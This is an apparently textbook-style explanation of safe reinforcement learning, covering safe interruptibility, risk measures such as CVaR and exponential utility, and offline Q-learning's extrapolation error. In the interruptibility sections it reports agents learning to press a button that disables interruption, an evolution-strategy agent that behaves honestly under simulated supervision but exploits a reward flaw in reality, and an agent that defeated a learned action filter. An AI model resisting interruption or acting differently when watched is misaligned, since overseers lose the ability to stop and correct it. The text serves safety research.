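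A small change makes SARSA safely interruptible as well. The update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator forced. This version, called Safe SARSA, still accounts for the agent's exploration but not for the operator's interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search over policies directly could also be made safely interruptible.

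The gridworld results fit their argument. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow did not. However, the gridworld departs from the assumptions behind the proof in several ways:

- Orseau and Armstrong's operator replaces the agent's action, and the program decides independently at each step whether to interrupt. In the gridworld, a single random draw can hold the agent in place for the rest of the episode.
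- Their proof keeps the probability of an interruption below 1 and lets it rise only gradually, so that the agent can keep exploring. It also requires every state to remain reachable from every other. The gridworld uses a fixed 50%, and a frozen agent can reach nothing until the next episode.
- The proof covers a table of values and unlimited exploration. Rainbow used a neural network, and its exploration rate fell to 1% within 900,000 steps.

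Rainbow's indifference also depended on how the program recorded an interruption. When the agent chose "left" on the interruption tile, the environment carried out "up" instead, so the agent stayed where it was. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up". Rainbow then learned, correctly, that "up" leads nowhere, and its estimate for "left" stayed high. If the program had recorded "left", the data would have shown "left" failing repeatedly. Q-learning would then have treated the interruption as part of the environment, and the button would have looked useful.

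### Island navigation

In the third world, the agent is in danger from the first step. A robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island to its goal, and if it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step, the environment gives the robot its distance from the nearest water. The designers want that distance to stay above zero both during and after learning.

Leike and colleagues report that Rainbow and A2C each stepped into the water more than 100 times before learning to reach the goal. One million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes, so if the count was close to 100, it happened in at most about 1% of them. But if entering the water broke a physical robot, even that rate would mean about 100 broken robots.

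The choice between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't address this failure. As on the cliff walk, SARSA would learn to keep its distance only after some accidents. Neither agent could treat the distance reading as a limit, so both ignored it. Using the reading as a limit requires an algorithm that learns under an explicit constraint.

### Whose action the update uses

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast between SARSA and Q-learning to SARSA being on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this division is too coarse. They distinguish the agent's chosen policy from the actions that reach the environment after a supervisor, a fault or a drink has altered them, and ask which of the two each algorithm evaluates.

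This separation allows two versions of the SARSA update. *Empirical SARSA* uses the next action actually carried out. *Virtual SARSA* draws the next action from the agent's chosen policy, as Safe SARSA does. Both are on-policy in the sense that they sample from the agent's current policy and take no maximum over actions. But Langlois and Everitt prove that Virtual SARSA converges to the same values as Q-learning, those of a world without modifications, provided its exploration fades and it still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

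They tested these algorithms and an *evolution strategy*, which tries out whole policies and keeps changes that raise the total reward. After 100 million training steps, they recorded whether each agent was more likely to move towards the button or the whisky, or away from it:

| Algorithm | Presses the button? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
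| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm passed one test and failed the other. Langlois and Everitt modified the original whisky test by using a smaller grid and biasing the drunk agent's random moves away from the goal, since uniform random moves do less harm in a small space. Virtual SARSA became more likely to press the button near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attributed this to instability from a fixed learning rate, because individual runs switched between strategies.

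*Discovering Agents* (2022), which restates the model as a causal graph, notes that an agent generally gets less reward if it ignores how its decisions may be overridden. An agent trained purely on reward therefore has a reason to work around its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

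A third test by Langlois and Everitt shows how far such adaptation can go. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task as intended earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

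Q-learning and Virtual SARSA chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both places, and were stopped. Empirical SARSA chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw unsupervised for 1 point. Its update accounts for interference with later actions but not with the action it is currently choosing, so it didn't learn to work honestly in reality, which would have earned 2 points. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, earning 3 points. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs.

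Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA may be preferable here, even though they earn the least, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward is flawed. An agent that ignores oversight doesn't learn to hide harmful actions, but it may still attempt them, and the supervisor has to catch those attempts.

### Language models with a one-bit warning

A more recent experiment replaced the learned values with written rules. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in five of the DeepMind worlds, including the off switch and the whisky but not the island. Each model planned its whole sequence of moves in advance. After every three episodes, it reviewed the results and rewrote a short list of rules for itself, while its weights stayed fixed.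 In the main condition, it also received one bit per step that showed whether the action was dangerous, but not why.

In the whisky world, agents didn't need warnings to learn to avoid the flask, because drinking lowers their own return. Agents that reviewed only their reward learned to avoid it after one round and scored 44, the same as agents that received warnings. Agents with a fixed prompt kept drinking and typically earned 1 point, which is the flask's 5 points minus the penalty for four steps, without reaching the gold. Gallego's hidden score also subtracts those 5 points, unlike the original.

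In the off-switch world, Claude learned to leave the button alone only when it received warnings. With warnings, its median score was 42, compared with 38 for agents that reviewed only their reward. Agents with a fixed prompt also scored 38 by taking the longer route over the button, so the reward feedback didn't create this behaviour but failed to remove it. Gemini's results were much less clear, because its scores with warnings ranged from 0 to 42 and it seldom pressed the button even without warnings.

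These are small experiments, with three seeds and nine episodes per run, and the danger signal was close to ideal. In the off-switch world, it fired exactly when the agent stepped on the button, so Gallego had already decided what counted as unsafe. When he added false warnings to half of all harmless steps, Claude's final score in the off-switch and whisky worlds did not fall, although the average across all five worlds fell by 15%. He did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be more harmful than false ones. The agents also had to do something dangerous before they could be warned about it. In the one run that Gallego reports round by round, Claude triggered three warnings in its first three episodes in each of these two worlds.

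### Which disturbance favours which method

A method that accounts for altered actions, such as ordinary SARSA, is safer when the disturbance is real damage that the agent should avoid, or noise that will persist in deployment. A method that ignores them, such as Q-learning, is safer when the disturbance is a supervisor whom the agent should not learn to evade, and it gives the better final policy when the disturbance is exploration that will stop. Neither method is enough if even the first contact with a hazard is too harmful, as on the island.

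A robot that has a human supervisor and failing motors faces both kinds of disturbance. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning can handle both if the designers record them differently. For an override, the program should store the action that was carried out, as in Leike and colleagues' corrected code. For the whisky, it should store the action the agent chose. The data will then show that a drunk agent often fails to move right when it chooses "right", as if the floor were slippery, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the flask.

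This works only when the alteration depends solely on what the agent's policy prescribes in its current state. It does not work when a supervisor inspects the whole policy, as in the simulation test. The designers also have to know in advance which disturbances the agent should avoid and which it should accept, because a broken wheel and a person holding the robot back could produce the same record of a failed move.

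## A choice between a safe and a risky route: valuing chance

SARSA and Q-learning both value an uncertain return at its mean. A designer can change that without changing which policy the algorithm evaluates. A choice between two routes illustrates the effect. Route A always returns 8. Route B returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −50, for an accident, with probability 0.05. Its mean return is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 50 = 8.9, so a risk-neutral agent takes route B. Suppose for now that the agent knows these figures, so that its choice depends only on its attitude to chance.

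### Three ways to weigh an accident

CVaR, the average return over the worst x% of outcomes, is the easiest measure to compute. Accidents happen on 5% of trips on route B, so the worst 10% of trips are half accidents and half ordinary trips, with an average return of (−50 + 12)/2 = −19. Route A always returns 8, so it is worth 8 under CVaR and every other measure below. Under CVaR, the agent therefore takes route A.

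The definition of CVaR matters when only a few outcomes are possible. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, define it for a continuous return as the mean of everything below a quantile. For route B, that definition would give −50 for the worst 10%, because the 10% quantile is 12 and only accidents lie below it. For discrete outcomes they give a different formula, the maximum over all numbers ν of ν − E[max(ν − R, 0)]/α, where R is the return and α is the chosen fraction. For route B, the maximum is at ν = 12 and equals 12 − (0.05 × 62)/0.1 = −19.

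The fraction α sets the degree of caution. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst outcome. For any α above 0.05, route B is worth 12 − 3.1/α, which exceeds route A's value of 8 once α is above 0.775. An agent that judges each route by its worst 75% of outcomes therefore takes route A, and one that uses the worst 80% takes route B. A risk-seeking agent can average the best outcomes instead. If it averages the best 10%, it values route B at 12, because all of those trips return 12.

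*Exponential utility* uses every outcome but weights them unequally. It values a return R at (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where log is the natural logarithm. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, a positive β makes it risk-seeking, and a β close to zero gives the mean (Granados and Pacheco, 2026, *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*). At β = −0.1, an ordinary trip on route B contributes exp(−1.2), or about 0.3, and an accident contributes exp(5), or about 148. Their average, weighted by probability, is 7.7, so route B is worth −10 × log 7.7, or about −20.4. At β = +0.1, the contributions are 3.3 and 0.007, and route B is worth about 11.5.

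The agent's choice changes at a β of about −0.0084, which is much closer to zero than −0.1. This threshold depends on the units of reward. If the designers doubled every reward, the choice would change at −0.0042, but the CVaR threshold would stay at 77.5%.

For small β, exponential utility is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Route B has a variance of about 183, so at β = +0.1 this approximation gives 18, more than the route can ever return. The true value is 11.5, but it has the defect of barely depending on how severe an accident is. If an accident returned −100 instead of −50, the mean would fall to 6.4 and a risk-neutral agent would switch to route A, but the risk-seeking value would still be about 11.5. At this accident probability, it would stay above 11.48 no matter how severe the accident was.

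Mihatsch and Neuneier changed the learning rule instead. The agent compares each new return with its current estimate, multiplies the error by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, and moves the estimate by a small fraction of the result. A κ between 0 and 1 makes the agent risk-averse, and one between −1 and 0 makes it risk-seeking. The estimate v settles where the weighted errors balance:

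(1 − κ) × 0.95 × (12 − v) = (1 + κ) × 0.05 × (v + 50)

At κ = 0.5, the solution is about 3.5, so the agent takes route A. At κ = −0.5, the solution is about 10.9. The choice changes at κ ≈ 0.13.

| Measure | Value of route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.9 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −19 | A |
| Average of the best 10% | 12 | B |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | −20.4 | A |
| Exponential utility, β = +0.1 | 11.5 | B |
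| Error weighting, κ = 0.5 | 3.5 | A |
| Error weighting, κ = −0.5 | 10.9 | B |

### Learning the values from experience

Error weighting requires only a small change to SARSA or Q-learning. Both algorithms already compute an error at every step, the target minus the old estimate, and the designer multiplies it by the appropriate weight. This can make either algorithm risk-averse or risk-seeking. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalizes the method by applying a utility function to the error, and proves that the resulting Q-learning algorithm converges. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the two fixed weights with a smooth curve. If the targets are normally distributed, this method's estimate settles exactly at the exponential-utility value.

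CVaR is harder to learn, because an agent cannot tell from one average how bad the worst tenth of outcomes is. *Distributional* methods estimate the whole distribution of returns, and the designer then applies a risk measure to it. In a simple version, the agent keeps 20 estimates for each action, one for the middle of each twentieth of the distribution. The lowest estimates the 2.5% quantile. A return above this estimate moves it up by a small step, and a return below it moves it down by a step 39 times as large, so it settles where 2.5% of returns lie below it. The other estimates use different step ratios.

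For route B, the lowest estimate settles at −50 and the other 19 at 12. Agents with different attitudes to risk can use the same 20 estimates. A risk-neutral agent can use the average of them all, which is 8.9, a risk-averse agent the average of the lowest two, which is −19, and a risk-seeking agent the average of the highest two, which is 12. But an agent with only five estimates, for the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles, would put all of them at 12, so its estimates for route B would not reflect accidents, however many it had suffered.

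In tasks with many steps, distributional methods bootstrap. They estimate the return distribution after an action as the reward plus the discounted return distribution of the next state and action. As with ordinary value estimates, the next action can come from the agent's exploring policy or from a different target policy.

In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) built an off-policy agent of this kind. It is an *actor-critic*, in which a critic network estimates the return distribution and an actor network learns to choose actions with a good CVaR. They first tested it on a simulated car that must cover a short distance. The car loses 10 points per step, earns 370 for reaching the goal, and has a 20% chance of losing another 25 on each step above a speed limit.

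A risk-neutral agent drove as fast as it could and spent 13 of its 24 steps above the limit. Its mean return was 79.8, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 15.6. The risk-averse agent stayed below the limit, took 33 steps and scored 48.0 on both measures. Compared with the risk-neutral agent, its mean return was about 32 points lower and its worst runs averaged about 32 points higher.

A competing algorithm, WCPG, also aimed for the best CVaR over the worst 10%, yet it drove as fast as the risk-neutral agent and scored 15.8. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that returns follow a normal distribution, which made it overestimate the CVaR of driving fast. Such an error would be large on route B, where the worst 5% of trips all return −50, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would average about −19 in its worst 5%.

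### One trip or many

Route B is a single gamble, but when an agent takes many in a row, its designers must also decide when to apply the risk measure. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes *static* risk, where the measure is applied once to the total return, from *dynamic* or *nested* risk, where it is applied at every stage to the values of later stages.

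Suppose a robot makes ten independent trips by route B, without discounting. Its total is 120 minus 62 for each accident. The worst 10% of runs have about two accidents each, so the static CVaR is about −3. Under nested CVaR, each trip is worth −19, and ten trips are worth −190. A total that low requires at least five accidents, which happens about once in 16,000 runs. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls this a drawback of dynamic risk, which "compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step".

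Static and nested CVaR can also lead to different choices. Suppose the robot has to use the same route for a whole series of trips. Over a long series, accidents average out and route B's higher mean matters more. Somewhere above 700 trips, the worst 10% of runs on route B have a better average than a run on route A, so an agent that optimises static CVaR takes route B. An agent that optimises nested CVaR compares −19 with 8 for each trip, so it takes route A however long the series is.

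An agent that reapplies static CVaR along the way may abandon its plan. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, an agent's first move gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the agent must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Before the first move, planning to gamble looks better because the worst 10% of outcomes are the cases in which the agent reaches this choice, and they average 0.7 with the gamble, compared with 0 for the certain option. But once the agent reaches the choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are −2, so it takes the 0.

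To keep to the plan, the agent has to remember that it is already in the unlucky tenth of cases and judge the gamble by its mean. In general, the best policy for static CVaR can depend on past events as well as the current state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with a foundational solution that adds the missing information to the state, which gives the learner more states to cover.

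Nested CVaR avoids the change of mind, because the agent rejects the gamble both in advance and on arrival. It also suits bootstrapping, since the agent can compute each value from the next reward and the next state's values. Kose and Ruszczynski (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, developed bootstrapped updates for nested risk measures and proved that they converge with probability one. But nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. In an extended version of Gagne and Dayan's example, with more random steps after the second choice, the nested agent accepts a guaranteed −4 to avoid a tiny chance of −5.

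One shortcut is to learn the return distribution and, in each state, take the action with the best CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that Dabney and colleagues introduced risk measures for choosing actions in distributional learning, but did not analyse the resulting policies. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) summarises later counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which the shortcut converges to neither the best static policy nor the best nested one. The shortcut resembles static CVaR because it uses the whole distribution of future returns, but it applies the same α again in every state, as Gagne and Dayan's inconsistent agent does.

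The shortcut has another problem if the agent learned its return distribution under a different policy. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the estimated CVaR of an action then doesn't account for the different actions the agent will take afterward. In a maze experiment, an agent that used CVaR only when acting had a mean return of −32 overall and −39 in its worst 5% of runs. When the agent also used CVaR during training, both means were −32.

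Exponential utility largely avoids the difference between static and nested risk, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Without discounting, ten independent trips are worth ten times as much as one, whether the agent values them together or trip by trip. At β = −0.1 the ten trips are worth −204. Like a nested-CVaR agent, the agent therefore does not become less cautious over a long series.

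Discounting complicates the calculation because the agent needs a different β at every step. Inside the exponential, multiplying a later return by γ has the same effect as multiplying β by γ. Algorithms for learning such values are recent. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents what it describes as the first Q-learning-style methods for the discounted problem, and *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how accurate the learned values are after a finite amount of data.

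### A risk-averse version of SARSA

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, kept SARSA's update but changed how the agent picks actions. The agent prefers the action with the highest Q(s,a) − wU(s,a) rather than the highest Q(s,a), where U is a risk indicator and the weight w sets the degree of caution. In their worked example, plain SARSA takes an action with an estimate of 0.4 and a risk indicator of 0.62. With w = 0.5, that action scores 0.09, so the risk-averse agent takes one with an estimate of 0.3 and an indicator of 0.37, which scores about 0.11.

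The indicator scales the agent's current estimates for the actions in a state to add up to 1, does the same for their latest targets, and compares the two sets. It then measures how much each action contributes to the mismatch. On route B, each accident would produce a target far from the estimate, while route A's estimate would soon stop changing.

However, a mismatch differs from a spread of returns. An unexpectedly good result can raise the indicator just as a bad one can, and an action that always causes the same harm may have a low indicator once its estimate has settled. Shahrooei and Baheri describe the uncertainty they address as inherent to the environment, but early in training a mismatch can also mean that the agent has not yet learned the value of an action, so their indicator reflects both kinds of uncertainty. Their proof that the agent visits hazardous states less often than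 plain SARSA if w is large enough assumes that actions leading to hazards build up a higher indicator.

They tested the agent on a cliff walk with added traps, which force it down towards the cliff whatever action it chooses. Each move loses 1 point, the goal earns 101, and falling off the cliff loses 49. The table gives the average return over the last 20 episodes and the average number of failures in a run, across 50 random seeds:

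| Grid and level of uncertainty | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low | 72.5 (72.7 failures) | 74.6 (61.5) | 88.0 (21.7) |
| 10 × 7, high | 69.8 (196.9 failures) | 84.3 (77.6) | 89.5 (30.1) |
| 30 × 21, high | −177.1 (523.6 failures) | 42.1 (362.7) | 55.6 (196.5) |

In the first row, the risk-averse agent had 70% fewer failures than SARSA and 65% fewer than Q-learning. Shahrooei and Baheri report reductions of 35% and 30% in their text, which does not match their own figures. Plain SARSA failed more often than Q-learning in all three settings, so evaluating the policy it explored with did not make it safer here.

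The risk-averse agent also had the highest mean return each time. On route B and in the car test, caution reduced the mean, as expected if the risk-neutral agent had already found the policy with the best mean. Here, the improvement on both measures suggests that the plain agents had not found that policy, and that the indicator helped partly by directing exploration. Directing exploration is useful for safety during learning, but the improvement is then weak evidence about the agent's attitude to chance.

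A slippery gridworld tests that attitude more directly. An ordinary move gives −1, and a slippery square gives a random reward between −12 and 10. If those rewards are spread evenly, they also average −1, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid the slippery squares. At the higher level of uncertainty, the risk-averse agent's return averaged −12.9, against −16.3 for SARSA and −14.1 for Q-learning. Its returns also varied less, with a standard deviation of 16.8, against 20.4 for SARSA and 18.5 for Q-learning, and it visited the slippery squares less often.

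The advantage largely disappeared when the agent could not observe its surroundings properly. In a third test, a rover had to cross terrain with hidden obstacles. With low uncertainty, the average number of collisions fell from about 2,806 to 2,663. With high uncertainty, it fell by only 1%, and the average return worsened from −248 to −264. On a larger map, both agents averaged about 30,027 collisions. When different states produce similar observations, the estimates and targets become unreliable, and so does an indicator calculated from them.

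### An off-policy agent that can seek or avoid risk

Granados and Pacheco used exponential utility, so one algorithm can produce risk-averse or risk-seeking behaviour, depending on a parameter β. They first tested it with a table of values in a 10 × 10 gridworld with a cliff, where the agent moves to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.2. Each move loses 1 point, and a fall loses 10 and ends the episode. After 50,000 episodes, agents with a negative β took longer paths away from the cliff, and agents with a positive β took the shortest path, right beside the cliff. Agents with a β close to zero learned risk-neutral policies.

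The risk-seeking agent, which has a positive β, takes a route like the one Q-learning takes on the ordinary cliff walk. Q-learning ignores the falls that its own random moves cause, whereas the risk-seeking agent counts the falls but gives them little weight.

Large values of β caused numerical problems. At β = −10, the value estimates exploded and the agent could not reach its destination. The same would happen quickly on route B, where an accident at β = −2 contributes exp(100), about 10^43, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. Granados and Pacheco therefore had their network estimate the logarithm of this quantity, and they rescaled and clipped its updates. The resulting algorithm, the risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic, learns off-policy from a replay buffer.

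They tested both attitudes on a simulated cart balancing a pole. To the right of a certain point, they added zero-mean random noise to the reward, which changed the spread of returns but not the mean. Across five random seeds, the agent with β = 1 preferred the noisy region, and the agent with β = −1 avoided it. Both kept a high average return. An earlier exponential actor-critic without the stabilising steps learned poor policies and showed no clear attitude to risk.

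The main comparison used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, which could earn reward by moving in either direction. Moving far enough one way brought random rewards with a standard deviation of 10, or 7 for Ant. Each algorithm trained for 1 million steps with 10 random seeds. The new agent spent little time in the noisy regions and had a higher return than the earlier exponential actor-critic on all three robots. Compared with mean-variance policy iteration, another risk-averse method, its return was similar on Swimmer and HalfCheetah and higher on Ant.

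These tests show that a risk-averse agent can learn off-policy, whereas Shahrooei and Baheri's agent learned on-policy. Granados and Pacheco also derive rules for improving a risk-sensitive policy from its own data, and approximate rules for improving it from another policy's data. But the danger in their robot tests was noise in the reward, which did no damage and never ended an episode. They also had to choose β separately for different tasks, and they warn that their stabilising steps may not be enough in every setting.

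### Discarded successes and missing accidents

Risk-averse training can discard the experience that an agent needs most. Suppose an untrained agent runs 100 episodes, reaches the goal in five, and learns only from the worst ten, which include none of the successes. If the other 95 episodes all ended with the same low return, the agent could not tell from the worst ten which actions were better, and it might never learn to reach the goal. Armengol Urpí and colleagues describe earlier on-policy methods for CVaR and related measures as extremely inefficient, partly because they discard samples in this way.

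Risk-sensitive agents need extra data even when they use every sample. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy for its objective. Under exponential utility, regret grows exponentially with the size of β and the length of an episode, whether the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking. For a risk-neutral agent, regret grows only polynomially with episode length. A risk-averse agent may therefore need much more exploration to learn its cautious policy than a risk-neutral one needs to learn its own.

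*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) describes an agent that learns a policy with a good CVaR by adding optimism to its estimated return distribution, which encourages it to take actions it has rarely tried. The final policy avoids risk, but the method does not keep the agent safe during learning.

No risk measure can account for an accident that is missing from the data. An agent that has to learn about route B by trying it has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of making 20 trips without an accident. All 20 returns are then 12, so the mean, the CVaR at every α, and the estimates from exponential utility and error weighting at every setting are also 12. Even the most risk-averse agent in the table would then take route B, and only an accident would correct its estimate.

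An agent can guard against this by lowering its estimates for actions it has little data about. This pessimism about the unknown differs from aversion to chance, but the two are easy to confuse in practice. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage gambling task, and it described 40.2% of them better than a model based on means. The distribution in their model represented uncertainty about the reward probabilities, so the measured "risk aversion" included an aversion to unfamiliar options. In simulations, more risk-averse models stayed longer with a familiar option after it had stopped paying.

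The difference matters when an agent cannot collect more data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained a risk-averse agent offline on recorded movements of simulated robots, after adding occasional random penalties for moving too fast or tilting too far. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the agent averaged 214 in its worst 10% of runs, compared with 66 for a risk-neutral counterpart. Their mean returns were similar, at 331 and 341. The risk-averse agent also had a component that imitated the recorded behaviour, which kept its actions close to the data. Without that component, an equally risk-averse agent averaged −55 in its worst runs and −52 overall.

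## Learning from a fixed dataset: valuing the unknown

The imitation component in Armengol Urpí and colleagues' offline agent protects it from a systematic error in the targets of Q-learning and related methods. Every value estimate contains some error, and the max in Q-learning's target often picks an action whose value is overestimated.

Suppose all ten actions in a state have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions the largest averages 0.56, and with a hundred it averages 2.51. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that errors have the same effect when they come from a network that fits its data poorly rather than from randomness in the environment.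 The paper proves that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates average to zero across the actions but have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions with C = 1, this lower bound is 1/3.

Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. In a corridor where every reward is 0, each square might offer ten actions that all lead to the next square, with γ = 0.9. If the last square's estimated value is 1.54, every action in the square before it has a target of 0.9 × 1.54 ≈ 1.39. Those actions' estimates have their own errors, so the largest estimate averages 1.39 + 1.54 ≈ 2.92. It averages 4.17 one square further back and approaches 15.4 far from the end, although every true value is 0.

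Overestimation does harm in practice because the errors differ between states, so bootstrapping passes on wrong rankings of actions. If every value were raised equally, the rankings would stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimates in the deep Q-network on several Atari games, and in two extreme cases the scores fell when the overestimates began. Their remedy, *Double Q-learning*, picks the best action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. If the two sets have independent errors, the average error in the ten-action example is zero. Their version for deep networks uses an older copy of the same network for the second set, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that this removes only part of the bias.

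### What acting can correct

An agent that can act during training can also correct an overestimate by trying the action, receiving a lower reward than expected and lowering its estimate. An offline agent can't do this, so it first tries the overrated action in deployment, where the result may be an accident.

The cliff walk shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose the dataset consists of careful walks along the top row, with one recorded action in each square on the route, and every estimate in the table starts at 0. Offline Q-learning computes a target for each recorded step by adding −1 to the highest estimate in the next square. Every square before the goal has untried actions whose estimates are still 0, so the target is always −1 + 0 = −1. The finished table has −1 for every recorded action and 0 for every untried one. The agent has learned nothing about the route, and at the start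 square it prefers any untried action, including the step off the cliff, to the recorded move up.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that Q-learning with a table of values, trained on a fixed dataset, learns the best policy for an imaginary world in which every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value estimate. A neural network replaces those initial estimates with extrapolated ones, which may be far too high. The paper calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*.

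They measured its effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another experiment, an offline agent that learned from an expert's data soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value. More data may not help. Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, describes an offline agent that failed to learn a running task from expert demonstrations and still failed with ten times as many.

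Even fresh data do not always correct these errors. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) illustrates this with a tree of seven states, where the agent chooses left or right twice and receives a reward at one of four endpoints. Every episode passes through the root, but only one in four reaches a given endpoint if the agent chooses left and right equally often. The agent therefore often updates its estimate for the root using endpoint estimates that it seldom corrects. Its network also shares parameters between states, so updating the estimate for one state can make a correct estimate for another wrong.

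To rule out missing data as the cause, they gave a learning algorithm every possible transition in a small environment and varied only how often it trained on each. For long periods, the error tended to grow in the states the current policy visited most. Without bootstrapping, visits reduced the error until the estimates converged. They also prove that in some problems with H levels of decisions, the number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to γ^−H. At γ = 0.9, ten more levels multiply this bound by about 2.9, so the bound matters mainly in problems with many levels.

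DisCor, their remedy, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On several robot manipulation tasks, its final success rate was about 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), a post about the same research, mentions earlier work in which Q-learning did best with data spread evenly over all states and actions. Collecting such data would mean trying the dangerous actions too. When errors persist despite new data, a robot can have an accident without correcting the estimates that led to it.

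### Restricting the actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, *batch-constrained Q-learning*, limits the actions the agent considers. In a small problem, the max in the target covers only actions that the dataset contains for that state. On the cliff walk, this excludes the zero values of untried actions from the max, so the penalty of −1 per step adds up correctly along the recorded route and the agent follows that route to the goal.

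With continuous actions, such as motor forces, the dataset rarely contains the same action twice. The algorithm therefore trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those recorded in comparable states. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, a version that stores its values in a table learns a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset.

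Early evidence favoured this restriction. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline algorithms on Atari data from a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of batch-constrained Q-learning for discrete actions did best.

### Lowering the values

*Conservative Q-learning* leaves every action available but changes the estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the network to minimise an objective whose most widely used form is:

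α × average[log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, recorded action)] + ½ × average[(Q(s, recorded action) − target)²]

Both averages run over the dataset, and the sum runs over all actions in state s. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down whichever actions have the highest estimates. The recorded action's estimate is subtracted, so minimising pushes it up. The squared term is the usual training error, which keeps the estimates for recorded actions near their targets. α sets the strength of the pessimism.

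Suppose a dataset holds 100 trips through a junction, after which each trip ends. The robot went left on 90 of them, with an average return of 5, and right on 10, with an average return of 6. With α = 0, the estimates equal these averages and the robot goes right. With α = 0.5, the objective is smallest when the estimates are about 5.15 for left and 4.63 for right, so the robot goes left. The choice changes at α = 0.225. If the junction had a third exit that no trip had used, the objective would have no squared term for that exit, and training would keep lowering its estimate.

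The estimate for left has risen above the recorded average, so the method does not make every value pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with a large enough α and a policy that changes slowly, the policy's average value under the learned estimates does not exceed its true value. If the agent picks each direction with probability proportional to exp Q, it goes right 37% of the time. Its policy is then worth 4.96 under the learned estimates, compared with 5.37 if the recorded averages are correct.

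In this example the penalty depends on the proportions in the data, not the amount. A dataset of 1,000 trips with the same split and averages gives the same estimates, although it leaves much less doubt about the route on the right. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the α needed for the guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, but the designers or a tuning procedure must lower α accordingly.

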